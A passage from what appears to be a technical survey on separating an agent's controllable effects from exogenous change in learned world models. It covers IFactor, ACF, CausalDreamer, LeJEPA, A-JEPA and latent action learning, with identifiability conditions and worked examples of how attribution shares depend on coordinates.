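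The equations leave no room for extra exogenous state. e is the only exogenous direction, because if a combination of e and x includes x, its next value depends on the action. The way they separated the rewards is a likelier explanation. They fitted a linear regression of the reward on the variables they had found and treated the residual as the agent's reward. In the data used for the fit, the residual is uncorrelated with the fitted part, whatever the variables are. This could remove much of the offsetting without any extra exogenous state.

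Another of their simulations had 15 exogenous variables, 15 controlled variables and an action consisting of a single number. Let b be the list of the action's direct effects on the 15 controlled variables. The action doesn't affect a combination of these variables with weights w for one step if w · b = 0, and there are 14 independent combinations like this. But each generally depends on the other controlled variables, so the action affects it later. Their faster "stepwise" algorithm first looks for combinations that don't respond to the action, then checks whether they depend on the rest of the state. Without that second check, it could accept any of the 14 combinations as exogenous.

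### Learning the variables from images

A robot that sees only camera images has to learn the state variables and which of them it controls at the same time. Sawada (2018), in *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World*, trained two networks whose output images had to sum to the observed image. One network was meant to draw an object that the agent moved, and the other was meant to draw obstacles. An extra loss encouraged each unit of the agent's network to respond to one action, but the networks still mixed up the two objects. Sawada fixed this by first training the agent's network on its own. Without this pretraining, the result in one environment was particularly misleading because some units in the agent's network tracked the agent's object with correlations as high as 0.996, even though the other network drew that object.

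Later methods built the separation into world models. Iso-Dream (2022) has one branch for controllable changes and another for uncontrollable ones. In Denoised MDP (2022), the policy uses only variables that are both controllable and relevant to the reward. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, object that neither method guarantees that the learned variables match the real ones. They also object to discarding uncontrollable variables that affect the reward. Discarding them does no harm if, as Denoised MDP assumes, they evolve independently of the controllable variables and the two kinds contribute separately to the reward. But a robot crossing a road has to avoid the cars, so its policy needs information about them even though it can't control them.

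Their own method, IFactor, has four blocks, which they illustrate with driving:

| | Affects reward | Doesn't affect reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Speed, position and direction | Music and air conditioning |
| Uncontrollable | Surrounding vehicles | Distant scenery |

A variable is controllable if the previous action affects it directly. It is relevant to the reward if it affects the reward directly or through other variables. The policy uses both blocks in the left column.

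Liu and colleagues prove that all four blocks are identifiable under two main assumptions. The first is that a smooth, invertible function maps the latent variables, along with any other influences on the reward, to the image and the total future reward. A car completely hidden behind a lorry could violate this, because the same image and reward could occur with or without the car. The second is that the effects of the latent variables on the image and reward vary enough from one state to another. A linear function fails this condition because its derivatives are the same everywhere.

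Under the theorem, each learned block matches the true block up to an invertible function. The learned block for speed and position therefore contains all the information about both and nothing from the other blocks, but it could store their sum and difference rather than each one separately. *DSReg* (2026) describes the same limitation in another family of world models, where a learned variable can remain a mixture of several true ones.

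The agent can still indirectly affect the variables in IFactor's uncontrollable blocks, so these blocks are not necessarily exogenous. Liu and colleagues point out that surrounding drivers may yield or block the way when the agent's car cuts in, and their transition model allows for this. The other cars still count as uncontrollable because the agent's action affects them only through its own car. Suppose a delivery robot steps into the road, a driver brakes, and another car rear-ends the braking car. IFactor would put both cars in an uncontrollable block. An auditor who concluded from this that the robot hadn't affected them would miss the cause of the accident.

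The label also depends on the frame rate. If the camera takes pictures half as often, a driver may have time to react between frames, which makes the traffic controllable. The largest exogenous block excludes the traffic in both cases.

### Comparing each action with doing nothing

In *From Pixels to Factors* (2026; preprint 2025), Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris try to recover individual controllable variables. Their method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), compares what happens after each action with what happens after a null action.

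Imagine a robot on a grid under a flickering lamp. Its action "right" affects only its column. The row and the lamp have the same distribution of next values as they would under the null action a0. If o is the current image and o′ the next one, then

T(o′ | o, right) / T(o′ | o, a0) = p(column′ | s, right) / p(column′ | s, a0).

The probabilities for the row and the lamp cancel. So does the unknown distortion that turns states into images, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The column is therefore the only part of the next state that affects the ratio, even though we computed the ratio from whole images.

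ACF gives each learned variable z_i its own score E(z_i′, a, z), which stands for the log probability of its next value, up to a constant. It estimates the log of the ratio above by adding up the differences

E(z_i′, a, z) − E(z_i′, a0, z)

over all the learned variables. During training, a classifier for each action uses this sum to distinguish that action's transitions from those of other actions. A correction accounts for how often the behaviour policy chose each action. Two more losses train the model to pick out the real next state from a batch and to work out which action the agent took.

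The theorem requires variability, smoothness and sparsity. Variability means that, for each variable, at least one action changes its distribution enough to distinguish that action from the null action. Smoothness means that the maps from states to images and from images to learned variables are smooth and have smooth inverses, and that the state space is connected. Sparsity means that, for each action, the difference between its score and the null action's varies with the next value of at most one learned variable. The scores must also match the true log probabilities. Under these conditions, each learned variable is an invertible function of one true variable, though the variables may be in a different order.

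The sparsity condition rules out learned variables that mix the true ones. Suppose the model had learned column + row and column − row instead of the column and the row. It could predict equally well, but "right" would change both learned variables, which the condition doesn't allow. In the proof, the gradient of the true log ratio has one nonzero entry, for the column, and the gradient of the learned log ratio also has only one. By the chain rule, the learned variable that responds to "right" can therefore depend only on the column. Connectedness and smoothness then prevent the column and row from swapping places in another part of the state space.

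But the sparsity condition describes the trained network rather than the environment, and Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues only conjecture that their classifiers encourage it. A correct representation can also violate it. In the Taxi task, for example, a taxi carries a passenger around a grid, and when the passenger is aboard, a single move changes both the taxi's position and the passenger's.

The researchers tested ACF on small images from four simulated tasks, with 150,000 transitions for each. To score a method, they matched each learned variable with a true one and measured how well the learned variable predicted the true one, with 1 being perfect. They also measured how much information each learned variable contained about the other true variables, which should be 0. Both scores are corrected for natural correlations between the true variables and averaged over five training runs.

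| Task | ACF, matched variables | Best other method, matched variables | ACF, worst leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid2D | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.000 |
| FourRooms | 0.792 | 0.151 | 0.014 |
| Taxi | 0.635 | 0.532 | 0.348 |
| DoorKey | 0.494 | 0.402 | 0.709 |

ACF has the highest average for matched variables on every task, but its lead is clear only in FourRooms, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap on the other three. In FourRooms, the variable that an action affects depends on which way the agent is facing, which caused problems for the other methods. The scores on Taxi and DoorKey are far from full recovery. Part of the shortfall in DoorKey is expected, because the agent can't move the door and the theorem covers only controllable variables.

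It is also unclear how much the comparison with the null action contributes. In a separate test on DoorKey, the matched score was 0.565 with the full method and 0.508 without the loss that makes this comparison, and the confidence intervals overlapped again. Removing the loss for predicting the next state reduced the score to 0.199.

In Taxi, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues then trained transition models on the learned variables and used the models for planning. Planning worked better with ACF's variables than with any others except those chosen by an expert. GCL, the closest rival, gave slightly more accurate predictions than ACF but worse planning results. The researchers suggest that GCL may have lost information the task required.

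ACF assumes that an action's effect is visible immediately. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025 preprint) acknowledges that some relevant variables can't be controlled in one step, or at all. ACF can therefore help identify what an agent changes directly, but a variable it misses isn't necessarily exogenous.

### Four groups without a guarantee

In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) add IFactor's four categories to a large world model after it has been trained. The model has 350 million parameters, turns each video frame into a latent representation and predicts the next one. They keep the encoder fixed and train four small networks, each of which turns the whole representation into one group of new latent variables. Only the two controllable groups receive the previous action as input, and only the two reward-relevant groups feed the reward predictor. The four groups together must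 reconstruct the original representation. Jha and colleagues then retrain the transition model to predict the new groups.

They compared planning with this model and with the original one, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1.

| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks from the training data | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| 6 variants with a new background, object or maze | 0.246 | 0.307 |
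| 4 new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain on the familiar tasks, because a model with the same amount of retraining but no groups scored 0.167. However, about 70% of the gain comes from one task, in which a robot finger turns an object, and the average improvement over the other nine is less than 0.01. CausalDreamer did better on the three variants with a new background or object and worse on all three with a new maze. Jha and colleagues ran 20 episodes per task and report no significance tests.

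Another experiment changed only the background of a scene and left the robot, actions and rewards the same. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the resulting change in the latent variables fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original representation. This is decent evidence that the split by reward keeps most background information out of the reward-relevant groups.

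No comparable evidence or identifiability theorem supports the split by controllability. All four networks receive the whole frame, which already shows where the robot's arm ended up. An "uncontrollable" group can therefore store the arm's position without receiving the action, and a "controllable" group can store the background without using the action. If the arm and the passing traffic both matter for the reward, the two reward-relevant groups could swap contents without changing the reconstruction or the reward prediction. The retrained transition model doesn't restore the distinction, since it uses the action to predict all four groups.

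Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the controllable groups capture the action's effect. They could test this by adapting their background experiment to start the simulator twice from the same state, take a different action each time and measure which groups change. For now, an auditor shouldn't treat the labels as findings about what the agent controls.

### What whole variables can't divide

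Even a perfect assignment of variables wouldn't separate the block's slide down the tilted table from the motion caused by the pusher. The block's position depends on the action, so all of its motion goes on the agent's side, including the slide. An auditor who attributed every change in a controllable variable to the agent would therefore count the sliding that happens while the pusher is paused as the agent's effect.

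Changing the position coordinates doesn't separate the push from the slide if the agent can push in every direction, because any coordinate with a downhill component still combines the two. Adding the slope to the state doesn't separate them either. If the slope varies by itself, it is an exogenous variable, but p(x′ | x, e, a) still combines its effect on the block with the effect of the push. *DWM* instead tries to split the motion within a single object.

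The assignment doesn't measure the size of an effect either. A curtain's position counts as controllable whether the robot brushes against the curtain or pulls it down. The learned variables alone aren't enough to measure the size, because IFactor and ACF recover them only up to invertible functions. Such a function could make a one-centimetre movement change a learned variable more than a one-metre movement does.

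Assigning variables also requires suitable data. IFactor treats a variable as controllable if its next value still depends on the action once we know the current state. If the robot always takes the same action in a given state, like the tank's controller, every variable looks uncontrollable, including the robot's own position. An unrecorded cause, like the headwind, can make an uncontrollable variable look controllable. For example, if the log omits a traffic light that both the robot and the cars obey, the robot seems to control the traffic. Dietterich and colleagues leave open how an agent should explore to learn the right assignment.

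Once the exogenous variables are known, they provide a check on splits made by subtraction. Whatever the action, an exogenous variable must satisfy

F_e(s, a) − F_e(s, a0) = 0,

where F_e is the part of the transition model that predicts e. If a learned model predicts that it will rain more when the robot turns left, the model is wrong, and an auditor can discover this without knowing the correct split for any other variable. A zero difference doesn't prove that a variable is exogenous, though. The action may affect it later, or may change its spread without changing its average, as when a robot shakes a table equally in both directions.

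## World models trained on images: which hidden coordinates are recovered, and what that does to the split

An auditor who subtracts a model's null-action prediction from its prediction for the action taken needs the difference to be in meaningful units. The boat's log was in metres, but IFactor and ACF recover hidden variables from images only up to an invertible function. Other methods leave less freedom in the choice of coordinates, and the remaining freedom determines whether it is meaningful to say that half of a change is the agent's effect.

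### Why images alone don't fix the coordinates

Suppose a camera turns the true state z into an image x = g(z), where g is unknown but invertible, so each image shows the full state. An encoder turns the image into a learned state. If one encoder outputs z, another could output T(z) for any invertible function T. With F as the true transition, the second model needs the transition

F̃(u, a) = T(F(T⁻¹(u), a)),

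which undoes T, applies the true transition and applies T again. Both models predict the same images.

When the mixing is nonlinear, requiring the learned variables to be statistically independent is not enough to rule out most choices of T, as Zhang and colleagues note in their work on controlled world models. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses independence to separate signals, such as two voices that reach two microphones, and it works if the mixing is linear and at most one signal is Gaussian.

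Two independent standard Gaussian variables form a round cloud of points. Rotating each point around the centre by 180 degrees times its distance from the centre moves (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5), so a straight line through the centre becomes a spiral. But each ring of points only turns in place, so the cloud's distribution doesn't change. The new coordinates are therefore also independent standard Gaussians, and no test of independence can distinguish them from the old ones.

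The missing information has to come from another source, such as how the state changes between frames or how it responds to actions.

### Actions as interventions

Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover hidden causes from data such as images. They treat actions as interventions on hidden variables, because an action that moves a robot but not a lamp is evidence that the two are separate variables.

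*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the log shows which variables someone intervened on at each step, but not the values they set. If a ball's horizontal and vertical positions vary as independent Gaussians with the same variance, any two perpendicular axes describe its movement equally well. The axes are no longer interchangeable if some interventions reset only the horizontal position. During training, CITRIS links each group of learned variables to just one intervention label. Two variables can remain mixed if people always intervene on both together, or never on either.

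CITRIS recovers the part of each variable that the intervention changes, which is called the "minimal causal variable". Suppose a ball rolls around in one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the same spot in the other box. CITRIS links the choice of box to the intervention and assigns the position within the box to a leftover group. This is a finer split than assigning the ball's whole position to the agent, but it works only because the intervention doesn't change the position within the box.

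Lippe and colleagues tested CITRIS on rendered images of objects with seven varying properties, such as position and colour. The learned variables predicted the right property with an average R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and the most closely related wrong one with an average of 0.04. These scores were computed after training a small network to translate the learned variables into the true properties, so they don't show whether the learned variables have sensible units. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) later tested CITRIS on a real device with known causes. CITRIS failed to recover them, even from synthetic images of the device, and the paper found no explanation.

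BISCUIT, a later method, doesn't need to know which variables an action affects. According to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), it assumes that each action either interacts with a given variable or doesn't, and that each variable has a different pattern of interaction across the actions. For n variables this takes at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 actions, so four can be enough for seven variables. Under these assumptions, BISCUIT recovers each variable up to an invertible function.

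Mechanism sparsity, which Lachapelle and colleagues proposed in 2022, assumes that each action directly affects only a few variables and that each variable depends on only a few others. The method selects the model with the fewest such connections among those that fit the data. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restates the result that this method recovers each variable up to order and rescaling, provided the pattern of connections distinguishes every variable from the others. This condition fails if two variables have exactly the same connections.

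### LeJEPA recovers the state up to a rotation

LeJEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of model that predicts learned states rather than pixels. It uses consecutive frames instead of interventions, training an encoder to give them similar learned states. An encoder could do this by giving every image the same output, so LeJEPA also requires the learned states to follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

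In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero assume that the true state is standard Gaussian as well, and that it changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is independent Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar consecutive states are. They prove that the training loss reaches its minimum exactly when the learned state is Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

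The proof compares how strongly different functions of the state correlate from one frame to the next. If ρ is 0.9, a linear function of the state has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. For Hermite polynomials, the standard building blocks for functions of Gaussian variables, the correlation is 0.9² = 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.9³ = 0.729 for the cubic. If a learned variable gets a tenth of its variance from the quadratic term and the rest from a linear one, its correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891. Any nonlinear term lowers the correlation, so making consecutive states as similar as possible rules out every nonlinear function, including the spiral, which passes the Gaussian test.

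Klindt and colleagues prove that, among systems with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, a linear result is guaranteed only for Gaussian ones. For other distributions, their theory still recovers each variable up to a monotonic function, one that always rises or always falls.

In simulations with up to 2,048 hidden variables, a linear function of the learned state predicted the true state with an R² above 0.999. The next experiments used images of Reacher, a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles came from the Gaussian process in the theorem, R² reached 0.95. When they came from a trained agent's episodes, a linear function of the true angles never explained more than half of the variance in the learned state. An auditor will usually have data of this second kind, which breaks several assumptions at once, since the joint angles of an agent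 that heads for goals don't follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution.

Training never reaches the exact minimum either. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the learned variables have exactly the required covariance, the total squared error in the state is at most D + D², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)). For δ = 0.018, this bound is 0.11 when ρ is 0.9 but 1.74 when ρ is 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weak for video with nearly identical consecutive frames, although recovery in the Reacher test was just as good at ρ = 0.99 as at ρ = 0.9.

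The theorem doesn't include actions. Zhang and colleagues' result, from the section on fixed controllers, includes them for linear Gaussian systems, but it also leaves the rotation of the hidden coordinates undetermined.

*DSReg* is designed to remove the rotation that mixes the learned variables. Its example is a robot that has to slide a cup without moving a nearby knife. If one learned variable mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, changing that variable moves both. The method rotates a trained encoder's learned state until the variables affect as few pixels as possible in total. It recovers each variable up to sign and order if no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels and their effects don't cancel.

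The condition on pixels fails for a drone filmed from above if the drone can appear anywhere in the image, because its horizontal and vertical positions both affect every pixel. The method then can't separate the two positions using raw pixels, though it might succeed with suitably processed images.

### A-JEPA recovers each variable up to an invertible function

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, drop the Gaussian assumption and rely on actions instead. (They are a different team from those behind IFactor and *World Action Verifier*.) In their setting, each of d hidden variables has its own random disturbance and its own transition rule, which can depend on the action and on the previous values of all the variables. They prove that if 2d + 1 actions have sufficiently different effects, every learned coordinate is an invertible function of one true variable.

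"Sufficiently different" is a condition on the rank of a matrix. For each action, the log of the probability density of each variable's next value has a slope and a curvature at a given point, so d variables give a list of 2d numbers. Subtracting the first action's list from those of the other 2d actions gives 2d new lists, none of which may be a weighted sum of the rest. Actions that meet this condition must exist for every state.

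Here is an example with one Gaussian variable and therefore three actions, evaluated at a next value of 0:

| Action | Mean | Variance | Slope | Curvature | Difference from first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | (1, 0) |
| Third | 0 | 4 | 0 | −0.25 | (0, 0.75) |

Neither difference is a multiple of the other, so the actions pass. If the third action had a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, its difference would be (2, 0), which is twice (1, 0), so the actions would fail.

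The number 2d + 1 comes from counting equations in the proof. The ratio between a next state's probabilities under two actions is the same in the true and learned coordinates, because the distortion cancels, as it did for ACF. The learned model treats its coordinates separately, so the log of this ratio can't contain a term that combines two of them. For any two learned coordinates, comparing the other 2d actions with the first gives 2d equations in 2d unknowns, which describe how each true variable depends on the two coordinates together. If the equations are independent, every unknown is zero, and each true variable depends on only one learned coordinate.

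This condition excludes exogenous variables, which matter for a split. If an agent can't affect the rain, for example, the slope and curvature for rain are the same under every action, so all their differences are zero and the 2d lists can't be independent. The theorem therefore covers only systems where every hidden variable responds to the action within one step.

If the noise is Gaussian, the actions must also change every variable's variance, because the curvature of a Gaussian's log density is −1/variance at every point. Motor settings would not meet this requirement if they changed how far a robot moves but not how predictable the movement is.

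The proof also does not cover true variables that depend on each other. The training objective favours learned states that spread out over a cube, and a weight λ controls how strongly. The theorem assumes that λ is greater than 1, and its proof assumes that the objective reaches its theoretical optimum. Together these assumptions require the learned states to fill the cube evenly, which makes the coordinates independent. If each coordinate depends on one true variable, the true variables must also be independent at any given moment, but the positions of a pusher and the block it pushes are not independent. Setting λ to 1 would remove the requirement to fill the cube, and the rest of the proof appears to work without it.

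### How well A-JEPA works in experiments

To turn the theory into a training method, Liu and colleagues use an additive-noise model,

sᵢ′ = fᵢ(s, a) + σᵢ(a) εᵢ,

where εᵢ is standard Gaussian noise. The action can change both the average next value, fᵢ, and the size of the noise, σᵢ. Their model, A-JEPA, predicts a mean and a variance for each learned coordinate. A contrastive term trains it to give low probability to next states from other transitions, which keeps the learned states spread out.

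They scored recovery by matching true variables with learned coordinates and averaging the rank correlations, so a perfect score is 1. For simulated systems with five hidden variables, the score was 0.857 with five different action settings and 0.959 with fifty. The theorem requires eleven, so the score was lower with too few actions but still fairly high. Recovery got worse when the actions could change only the means or only the variances, as one would expect from the rank condition. When the researchers removed parts of the observations so that the rest no longer determined the state, the score fell from 0.958 to 0.531. The score also depended sharply on how they weighted the two parts of the loss. It peaked with 51% of the weight on prediction and was low when that weight was below 50%.

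They then trained A-JEPA on images from simulated control tasks. These are results from the runs they used to choose the number of learned coordinates:

| Task | Learned coordinates | True variables scored | Recovery score | R² of prediction 5 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 2 | 0.926 | 0.973 |
| Robot arm moving a cube | 14 | 7 | 0.865 | 0.999 |
| PushT | 10 | 7 | 0.620 | 0.919 |

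In PushT, the block responds to the action only when the pusher touches it, so the rank condition fails in many states. This may partly explain the low recovery score.

In the cube task, PLDM, one of the two rival methods, kept nearly all the information about the state, since a nonlinear decoder could recover the true variables with an R² of 0.989. Its recovery score was only 0.485 because its coordinates mixed several variables. A-JEPA scored higher than both rivals on all the visual tasks. But Liu and colleagues chose the number of coordinates partly by A-JEPA's own recovery scores and used the same number for the rivals, which probably favoured A-JEPA.

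A-JEPA also transferred well to unfamiliar robots. After training on three kinds of robot arm, it predicted its own learned states 20 steps ahead on two kinds it had not seen, with an R² of about 0.91 and 0.90. LeWM, the world model that *DWM* extends, scored 0.01 and 0.52.

None of these results show that the learned coordinates have usable units. Rank correlation measures only whether two quantities rise and fall together, so a learned coordinate equal to the true position gets the same score as one equal to the cube of that position.

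### How an equal split becomes 73%

The calculations from here on are derived from the theorems and don't appear in the papers. Suppose a hidden position is 1 now, would be 2 after the null action, and is 3 after the actual action. Drift and action each contribute 1, so the action's share of the change is 50%. The table shows the same event in other coordinates.

| Learned coordinate | Now, after null action, after actual action | Drift | Action | Action's share |
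|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5s + 2 | 7, 12, 17 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| s³ | 1, 8, 27 | 7 | 19 | 73% |
| log s | 0, 0.69, 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 37% |

An increasing function can turn 1, 2 and 3 into any three increasing numbers, so the action's share could be anything strictly between 0% and 100% across models that all predict the same images.

If an action leaves a hidden variable unchanged, it also leaves every function of that variable unchanged. A continuous invertible function of one variable is monotonic, so even if the model recovers only such a function of the variable, we can still tell whether the action pushed with the drift or against it.

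When outcomes are random, an action with zero average effect in one coordinate can have a nonzero average effect in another. Suppose the null action always leads to 2, while another action leads to 1 or 3 with equal probability. The average is 2 either way, but in the cubed coordinate the averages are 8 and 14, so the action seems to increase the variable. An auditor should therefore compare whole distributions to tell whether an action affected a variable.

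A-JEPA's theorem allows a specific distortion of this kind. If the learned states fill the cube evenly, each coordinate is the true variable's percentile in the training data, possibly in reverse. Suppose the true variable is standard Gaussian, and drift and action each raise it by 1:

- Starting from 0, the percentile goes from 50 to 84.1 to 97.7, so the action's share is 28%.
- Starting from −2, it goes from 2.3 to 15.9 to 50, so the action's share is 72%.

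The agent did the same thing both times, but its share fell from 72% to 28% because values near the average are more common in the data.

The additive-noise version could in principle avoid this. If the noise is exactly Gaussian in both a true variable and its learned coordinate, the monotonic function between them must be a straight line, which preserves shares, as the second row of the table shows. But A-JEPA's encoder confines its outputs to values between 0 and 1, so their noise can't be exactly Gaussian. We don't know how far the relationship departs from a straight line in practice, but Liu and colleagues could find out by plotting the learned coordinates against the true variables.

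### What a rotation preserves

LeJEPA's rotation affects the split less. In the drifting room from *DWM*, the drift was (4, 2) and the push was (3, −1). If the learned coordinates are turned by 90 degrees, these become (−2, 4) and (1, 3). The lengths are still about 4.5 and 3.2, and the cosine of the angle between them is still 0.71. But the rotation changes how much of each vector lies along each coordinate, so a push that affects only the horizontal position may appear to affect both coordinates.

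Because the angle doesn't change, *DWM*'s orthogonality loss would still penalise the correct split if LeWM recovered the position up to a rotation, with equal spread in both directions. (LeWM imposes the same Gaussian constraint as LeJEPA.)

The lengths are also relative to each variable's spread in the training data, because the theorem assumes that every true variable has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a robot's position had a standard deviation of 1 metre east to west and 4 metres north to south. If drift carries the robot 1 metre east and its action moves it 1 metre north, the learned lengths are 1 and 0.25, so the action's share is 20% instead of 50%. The same action would look larger if the robot's north–south position had varied less during data collection.

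### What a few measurements would add

An auditor who knows the robot's true position in a few of the images can find the curve that relates a learned coordinate to metres. The auditor then converts the null-action prediction and the actual prediction into metres before subtracting. The changes of 7 and 19 in the cubed coordinate can't be converted on their own, because the same change corresponds to different distances at different positions.

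If a learned coordinate is related to a single variable by a straight line, two exact measurements of that variable are enough to convert one to the other. If a rotation has mixed N variables, recovering one of them generally takes N + 1 measurements, or 193 for a learned state with 192 independent coordinates. This is a practical reason to separate the variables first, as *DSReg* tries to do.

When the relationship between coordinate and position is curved, the most useful measurements are those close to the null-action prediction. In the cubed coordinate, suppose we know that 1 means 1 metre and 27 means 3 metres. The null-action prediction of 8 could then be anywhere between 1 and 3 metres, so the action's share is completely unknown. Now suppose an image at coordinate 6 shows a position of 1.82 metres and another at coordinate 10 shows 2.15 metres. Since the curve always rises, the null-action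 prediction lies between these two positions, and the action's share is between 42% and 59%. If the agent rarely pauses, though, there may be few images of states near the null-action prediction.

In some models, part of the state has known units. In IADD, the two-stage model from the section on combination operators, null-action data can determine the observable part of the intermediate state exactly. For the latent part, a second theorem by Liang and colleagues gives recovery only up to a reordering of the variables and an invertible function of each one. An auditor could therefore calculate how much of a change in recorded speed came from the action, but could not do this for a latent variable.

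Even when the units are known, the split depends on which quantity is chosen. Suppose a cart is rolling at 1 metre per second. The slope alone would bring it to 2, and with its motor on it reaches 3, so the motor accounts for half of the increase in speed. But kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so it rises from 1 to 4 to 9 in suitable units, and the motor accounts for 5 of the 8 units gained, or 62.5%. An auditor investigating a collision would probably want the energy figure, because the damage depends more directly on energy than on speed.

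## Video without action labels: inferring the actions as well as their effects

Every split so far has relied on a record of the agent's actions, which most video lacks. A recording of someone stacking cups shows the hands and the cups but not the commands that moved them, so a model trained on it has to infer the actions as well as their effects.

Latent action learning infers actions from unlabeled video using two networks. The encoder receives two successive frames and outputs a code, which is a symbol or a short list of numbers. The predictor receives the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame. Both networks train together to reduce the prediction error. The first frame already shows the scene, so ideally the code adds only the action. In LAPO, an influential version by Schmidt and Jiang, the trained encoder then assigns codes to a large collection of videos, and a policy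 learns to predict the code from the current frame. A small set of examples with known actions is enough to train a final network that translates codes into actions.

Suppose a camera films the boat that moves 4, 5 or 6 metres a minute, depending on the throttle. A successful model would use three codes, one for each movement, and predict exactly. But the video doesn't show which code is the null action. An auditor who took the 5-metre code as the reference would get an environment part of 5 instead of 4. One labelled minute at throttle 0 would prevent this mistake.

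### Copying the next frame, or ignoring the code

In *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, Lachapelle (2025) describes two ways a model can predict the second frame perfectly without learning the actions. In one, the code can hold as much detail as an image, so the encoder can pass the whole second frame to the predictor, which outputs it unchanged. To prevent this, researchers usually restrict the code to a few symbols or numbers.

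The other failure occurs when the policy is deterministic. The first frame then determines the action and therefore the second frame, so the predictor doesn't need the code and the encoder can give every pair of frames the same code. In a film of the thermometer in the chilled tank with its original controller, each temperature would be followed by 0.4 times that temperature, a rule the predictor could learn without any code.

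Adding a little randomness to the policy only partly solves the problem. In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analyse a version in which both networks are linear. They find that the predictor can account for whatever part of the action follows from the current observation, leaving only the random part for the code. When the engineer added a random signal r to the tank's controller, the temperature followed x′ = 0.4x + Br, so the code could simply be r. A code of zero would then mean that the controller followed its usual rule, not that the chiller was off. At 10 degrees, an auditor who treated zero as the null action would attribute the whole 6-degree drop to the environment, although the tank loses only 1 degree on its own if A is 0.9.

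The linear model also has the ambiguity h(s) from the first section. Its prediction is a multiple of the current observation plus the code's contribution, and any share of the observation can move from one term to the other. Zhang and colleagues remove this ambiguity by shifting both of the encoder's frames by one random amount and the predictor's frames by another. The code is then zero whenever nothing moves. In the boat example, this is the rule that assigns the whole change to the agent, including the movement caused by the water's current.

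Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, tested for copying in a robot model called LAPA. They used pairs of videos in which two different robots made the same movement. They gave the encoder the first frame of one video and the second frame of the other, and gave the predictor the same first frame. If the code had held only the movement, the model would have predicted the first robot in its new position, but the predicted frame resembled the other robot. It matched the first robot's actual next frame 7.3 decibels worse than in normal use, which means more than five times the squared error. It matched the other robot's frame only 1.9 decibels worse than when the model saw that robot throughout.

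This is good evidence that the code can contain information about a robot's appearance, but weaker evidence about ordinary video, where robots don't change bodies between frames and so there is no such change to encode.

### Lachapelle's theorem

Lachapelle gives conditions under which neither failure can happen. There are finitely many actions and at least as many codes, and the next frame is an exact function g(x, a) of the current frame x and the action a. The encoder outputs a probability for each code, which must vary continuously with the two frames. The training loss is the prediction error plus a penalty on the entropy of these probabilities, which measures how far the encoder is from choosing a single code. The theorem uses four conditions on the data:

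- **Continuity.** For each action, g changes continuously with the current frame.
- **Distinct effects.** In every state, different actions lead to different next frames.
- **Connected support.** The states in which the data contain a given action form one connected region.
- **Overlapping support.** For any two actions, these regions share at least one state.

Together they secure three requirements on the code:

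| Requirement | What it means | Conditions used |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | State and action together fix the code | Continuity, distinct effects |
| Disentanglement | An action has the same code in every state | The same two, plus connected support |
| Informativeness | Different actions have different codes | All four |

The proof starts by showing that, given continuity and distinct effects, some encoder and predictor bring both parts of the loss to zero. Any model that minimises the loss must therefore bring both parts to zero too. Zero entropy means that the encoder always gives one code a probability of 1, so it is deterministic.

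A deterministic code can still change its meaning between states. In Lachapelle's example, code 1 stands for "left" and code 2 for "right" in one state, and the meanings are swapped in another. The predictor takes the current frame as input, so it can decode the actions correctly in both states. But anyone who learned to translate the codes in the first state would get every action in the second state backwards.

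Connected support prevents an action's code from changing between states. For a gripper that moves left or right along a bench, the probability that a left movement gets code 1 is always 0 or 1, and it varies continuously with the gripper's position. If the video contains left movements all along the bench, the probability can't switch from 1 to 0 without passing through the values in between, so left movements get the same code everywhere. If the video shows only two separate work areas, the code can switch in the gap between them.

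Now suppose "left" and "right" shared a code. In a state where both occur, the predictor would receive the same frame and code for both, and would have to predict the same next frame. The real next frames differ, so the prediction error couldn't be zero. Informativeness needs overlap because this argument only works if both actions occur in the same state.

The overlap can be very thin. If the gripper always moves right on the left half of the bench and left on the right half, its policy is deterministic, but the two regions still touch in the middle, which satisfies the condition as Lachapelle defines it. The theorem holds because it allows only continuous predictors, and a predictor that ignored the code would have to jump from one movement to the other at the midpoint. A real network can make the change so steep that the loss barely rises, so I wouldn't rely on the guarantee here. Even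 with the right codes, the video wouldn't show what a left movement does on the left half, the same lack of action excitation as in the tank example.

The assumption that different actions have distinct effects can also fail in ordinary scenes. If the gripper is against a wall, moving towards the wall and staying still produce the same frame.

### Different people, different policies

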